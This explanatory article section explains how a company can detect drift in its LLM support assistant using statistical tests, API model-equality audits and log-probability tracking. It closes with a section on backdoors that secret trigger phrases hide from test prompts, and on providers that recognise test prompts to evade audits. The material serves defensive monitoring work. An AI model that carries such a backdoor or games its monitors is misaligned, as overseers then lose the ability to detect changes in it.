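### Four causes of a change

Suppose the support assistant refuses more refunds in October than in September. The kettle company can narrow down the cause by sending the same test prompts both directly to the model and through the complete assistant, then comparing both sets of results with live conversations.

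| Cause | Prompts sent straight to the model | Prompts sent through the assistant | Live conversations | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider altered the model | Results change | Results change | Results change | The provider's changelog |
| The company changed a prompt or document | No change | Results change | Results change | An approved change at about that time |
| Customers ask different things | No change | No change | Results change | More messages on a new subject, such as a recall |
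| Someone tampered with the system | Depends on what they altered | Depends on what they altered | Results may change | A file, prompt or document that differs from the approved version |

Tampering does not produce a distinctive pattern in test results. A malicious document affects them just as a new returns policy would, except that nobody approved the document. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites these incidents as a reason for monitoring. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, but test results alone could not have distinguished these causes.

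A provider can also change a model's answers by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. Nobody detected them for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. An update to the model server could cause a similar change even at the kettle company, which runs its own copy of the weights.

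If a language model judges the assistant's test answers, a change in the judge can look like drift in the assistant. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Since those answers never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge.

### Comparing test prompts with a baseline

For a basic test, the company writes 200 refund requests from invented customers, all valid under its rules. It connects the assistant to the fake refund service, sends it the requests, and counts the refusals. The first result is the baseline, and the company repeats the test at intervals with the same settings.

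Suppose the assistant refuses 8 of the 200 requests at first and 18 a month later. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *p* is the rate for both tests together, the usual test for two proportions is:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/200 + 1/200))

Here *p* is 26/400, or 6.5%, so *z* is 0.05/0.0247, or about 2.03. The p-value is about 0.04, so if nothing had changed, about 4% of such comparisons would show a difference at least this large. The evidence is borderline. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

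### False alarms from daily tests

At the 5% significance level, a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the company ran 30 independent tests in a month, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

*Who Drifted* measured a similar problem in a common way of monitoring judges, which repeats a significance test at the 5% level on a moving window after every new observation. This method raised false alarms on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

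Tests that share a baseline are not independent. If the company compares each day's 200 new answers with the same 200 baseline answers, the chance of a false alarm during the month falls to about 50%. But the false alarms tend to occur in clusters, because an unusually low baseline makes many later days look bad.

### When the same prompts break the simple test

The simple test also assumes that all 400 answers are unrelated, which is wrong if the company sends the same prompts both times. The assistant is more likely to refuse a request in October if it refused the same request in September. McNemar's test allows for this by counting only the requests whose outcome changed.

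If the eight requests refused at first are all among the 18 refused later, ten outcomes changed from approval to refusal and none changed the other way. If the assistant had not changed, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so the p-value is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. If instead the 18 refusals were all new and the original eight requests now succeeded, the p-value would be about 0.08. The totals are the same in both cases, so the company should keep the result for each prompt.

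A fixed set of prompts also becomes less representative as customers' questions change, so the company should occasionally add new prompts and record a new baseline for them.

### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small increases from one day to the next. Suppose the company draws 50 prompts at random each day from a large pool. It normally expects two refusals (4%) and wants to notice a rise to 9%, or 4.5 a day. The formula is:

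*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of refusals on day *t*, and *k* is a value about halfway between the normal level and the level the company wants to detect. With *k* = 3, the sum starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches a limit *h*, here 6:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

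The alarm comes on day 6, although none of these days would differ significantly from the baseline of 8 in 200 by itself. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection:

| Limit *h* | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise to 9% | Average days to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 6 | 515 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 8 | 2,600 | 5.9 | 32 |

These figures assume that the normal rate is exactly 4%. If it is really 6%, the last column shows the time between false alarms, which is about 20 days for the middle row. A baseline of 8 refusals in 200 can't rule this out, because it is compatible with any true rate from 2% to nearly 8%. The company should collect a few thousand answers before it sets the limit.

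An application's operator should set the drift detector's alarm threshold for the model the application uses. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors for drift within long conversations. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one other model and 1 of 18 on another.

### Testing continuously with a fixed error rate

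A sequential test limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often the company checks the results. It works like a series of bets that the refusal rate has risen from 4% to 9%. The company keeps a score that starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies the score by 0.09/0.04 = 2.25, and each approval multiplies it by 0.91/0.96, or about 0.948.

If the rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier example, 18 refusals in 200 would bring the score to about 129 and trigger an alarm, while 8 refusals would leave it at about 0.02.

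Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a more general version. It gives the same prompts to the original and the current model, scores both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and updates the total *W* after each pair:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(*b*ₜ) − φ(*b*′ₜ)) / e^ε

Here *b*ₜ and *b*′ₜ are the two scores, φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers how to bet, and ε is the amount of change the user will tolerate. The test stops when *W* reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. The researchers ran the test on versions of Llama 3 8B whose safety training they had partly undone. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time and flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time.

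The disadvantage is that the score keeps falling while the model's behaviour stays the same, so a later change takes longer to detect. With 50 prompts a day, the simple version for refunds would detect a rise to 9% in about two and a half days if the rise happened at the start, but in about 26 days if it came after a normal month. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum never falls below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. Alternatively, the company could restart the sequential test every month, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

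### Checking which model an API serves

The kettle company can check its own weights by comparing their hashes. If it rented the same open-weight model from a provider, it would see only the answers, and the provider could save money by secretly using a cheaper model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The test checks whether answers from the two sources match at fewer positions than answers from the same source do. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected a median of 77.4% of the alterations in simulations, such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

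In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) for Meta's Llama models failed this test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

A provider can hide a cheaper model by using it for only some of the requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest provider.

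*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by looking for individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. The test needs a local copy of that model to calculate how surprising each answer is. It first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as those caused by the provider's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. It then counts the answers that still look unusual.

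With 200 requests and at most 16 cents in API charges, *API-TAIL* usually detected when a provider replaced 10% of its answers, succeeding in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of model and settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Model Equality Testing and the test from Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected nothing at the 10% replacement rate once they had to allow for the same differences that honest endpoints show.

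The researchers ran their own adaptations of both rival tests, so an independent comparison would be useful. *API-TAIL* almost never detected one older version of the advertised model when the answers were long. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, it also wrongly flagged an honest provider that had added its own system prompt.

Substitution may be a bigger problem at unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three such services. A fingerprinting program, which compares answers with those of known models, matched 11 of the endpoints (46%) to a model other than the one advertised. In a test with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

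Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that the program identified as GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. But the model they sold scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, so the match may be wrong. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check, but their accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have cut the model's reasoning to save money.

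A trusted execution environment could provide stronger proof. It is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. However, the provider has to install the hardware and offer the certificates.

### Tracking changes in output probabilities

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. These contain much more information than the text alone. A method by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sends the single letter "x" every hour, requests one token in reply and compares the average log probabilities before and after a given time.

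This was enough to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later developed B3IT, which needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter which one appears.

The table gives the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each row comes from the paper that introduced that method, and the two papers used somewhat different sets of altered models.

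| Method | What the API must return | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

In the first study, Model Equality Testing cost $146 a year and had an AUC of 0.67. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on the OpenRouter gateway returned log probabilities. B3IT found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints in its study.

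### What a measured change means

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code. The study drew attention to the need for monitoring, but its measures don't clearly show that the models had become less capable. If half the numbers were prime, a model could score 50% by always giving the same answer, so a change in the answer it usually gives could look like a loss of mathematical ability. Code with a formatting mistake may also be correct apart from the formatting. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different, so the study did not uncover a secret change.

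A change can also be missed if the company looks only at an overall score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) altered models by known amounts and found that an overall average would have missed the drift, because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Some changes disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. The company should therefore report refusals, wrong refunds and leaks separately, and test the assistant with the same reasoning settings that customers get.

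### Whether drift monitoring catches attacks

A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase leaves ordinary answers unchanged, so test prompts without that phrase will not reveal it. If the backdoor was already in the weights when the company recorded its baseline, there is no change to detect.

Monitoring is more likely to detect a backdoor if someone adds it to a model already in use, because the extra training may slightly alter the model's other answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues list backdoors among the dangers that justify tracking, but they tested only fine-tuning, random noise and the removal of weights. Their method and those they compared it with all had difficulty detecting fine-tuning with small adapters, which an attacker could use to add a backdoor. A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model.

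No published study appears to show that drift monitoring has caught an attack. Log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. Another method, B3IT, found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, the replacement of one Mistral model with another.
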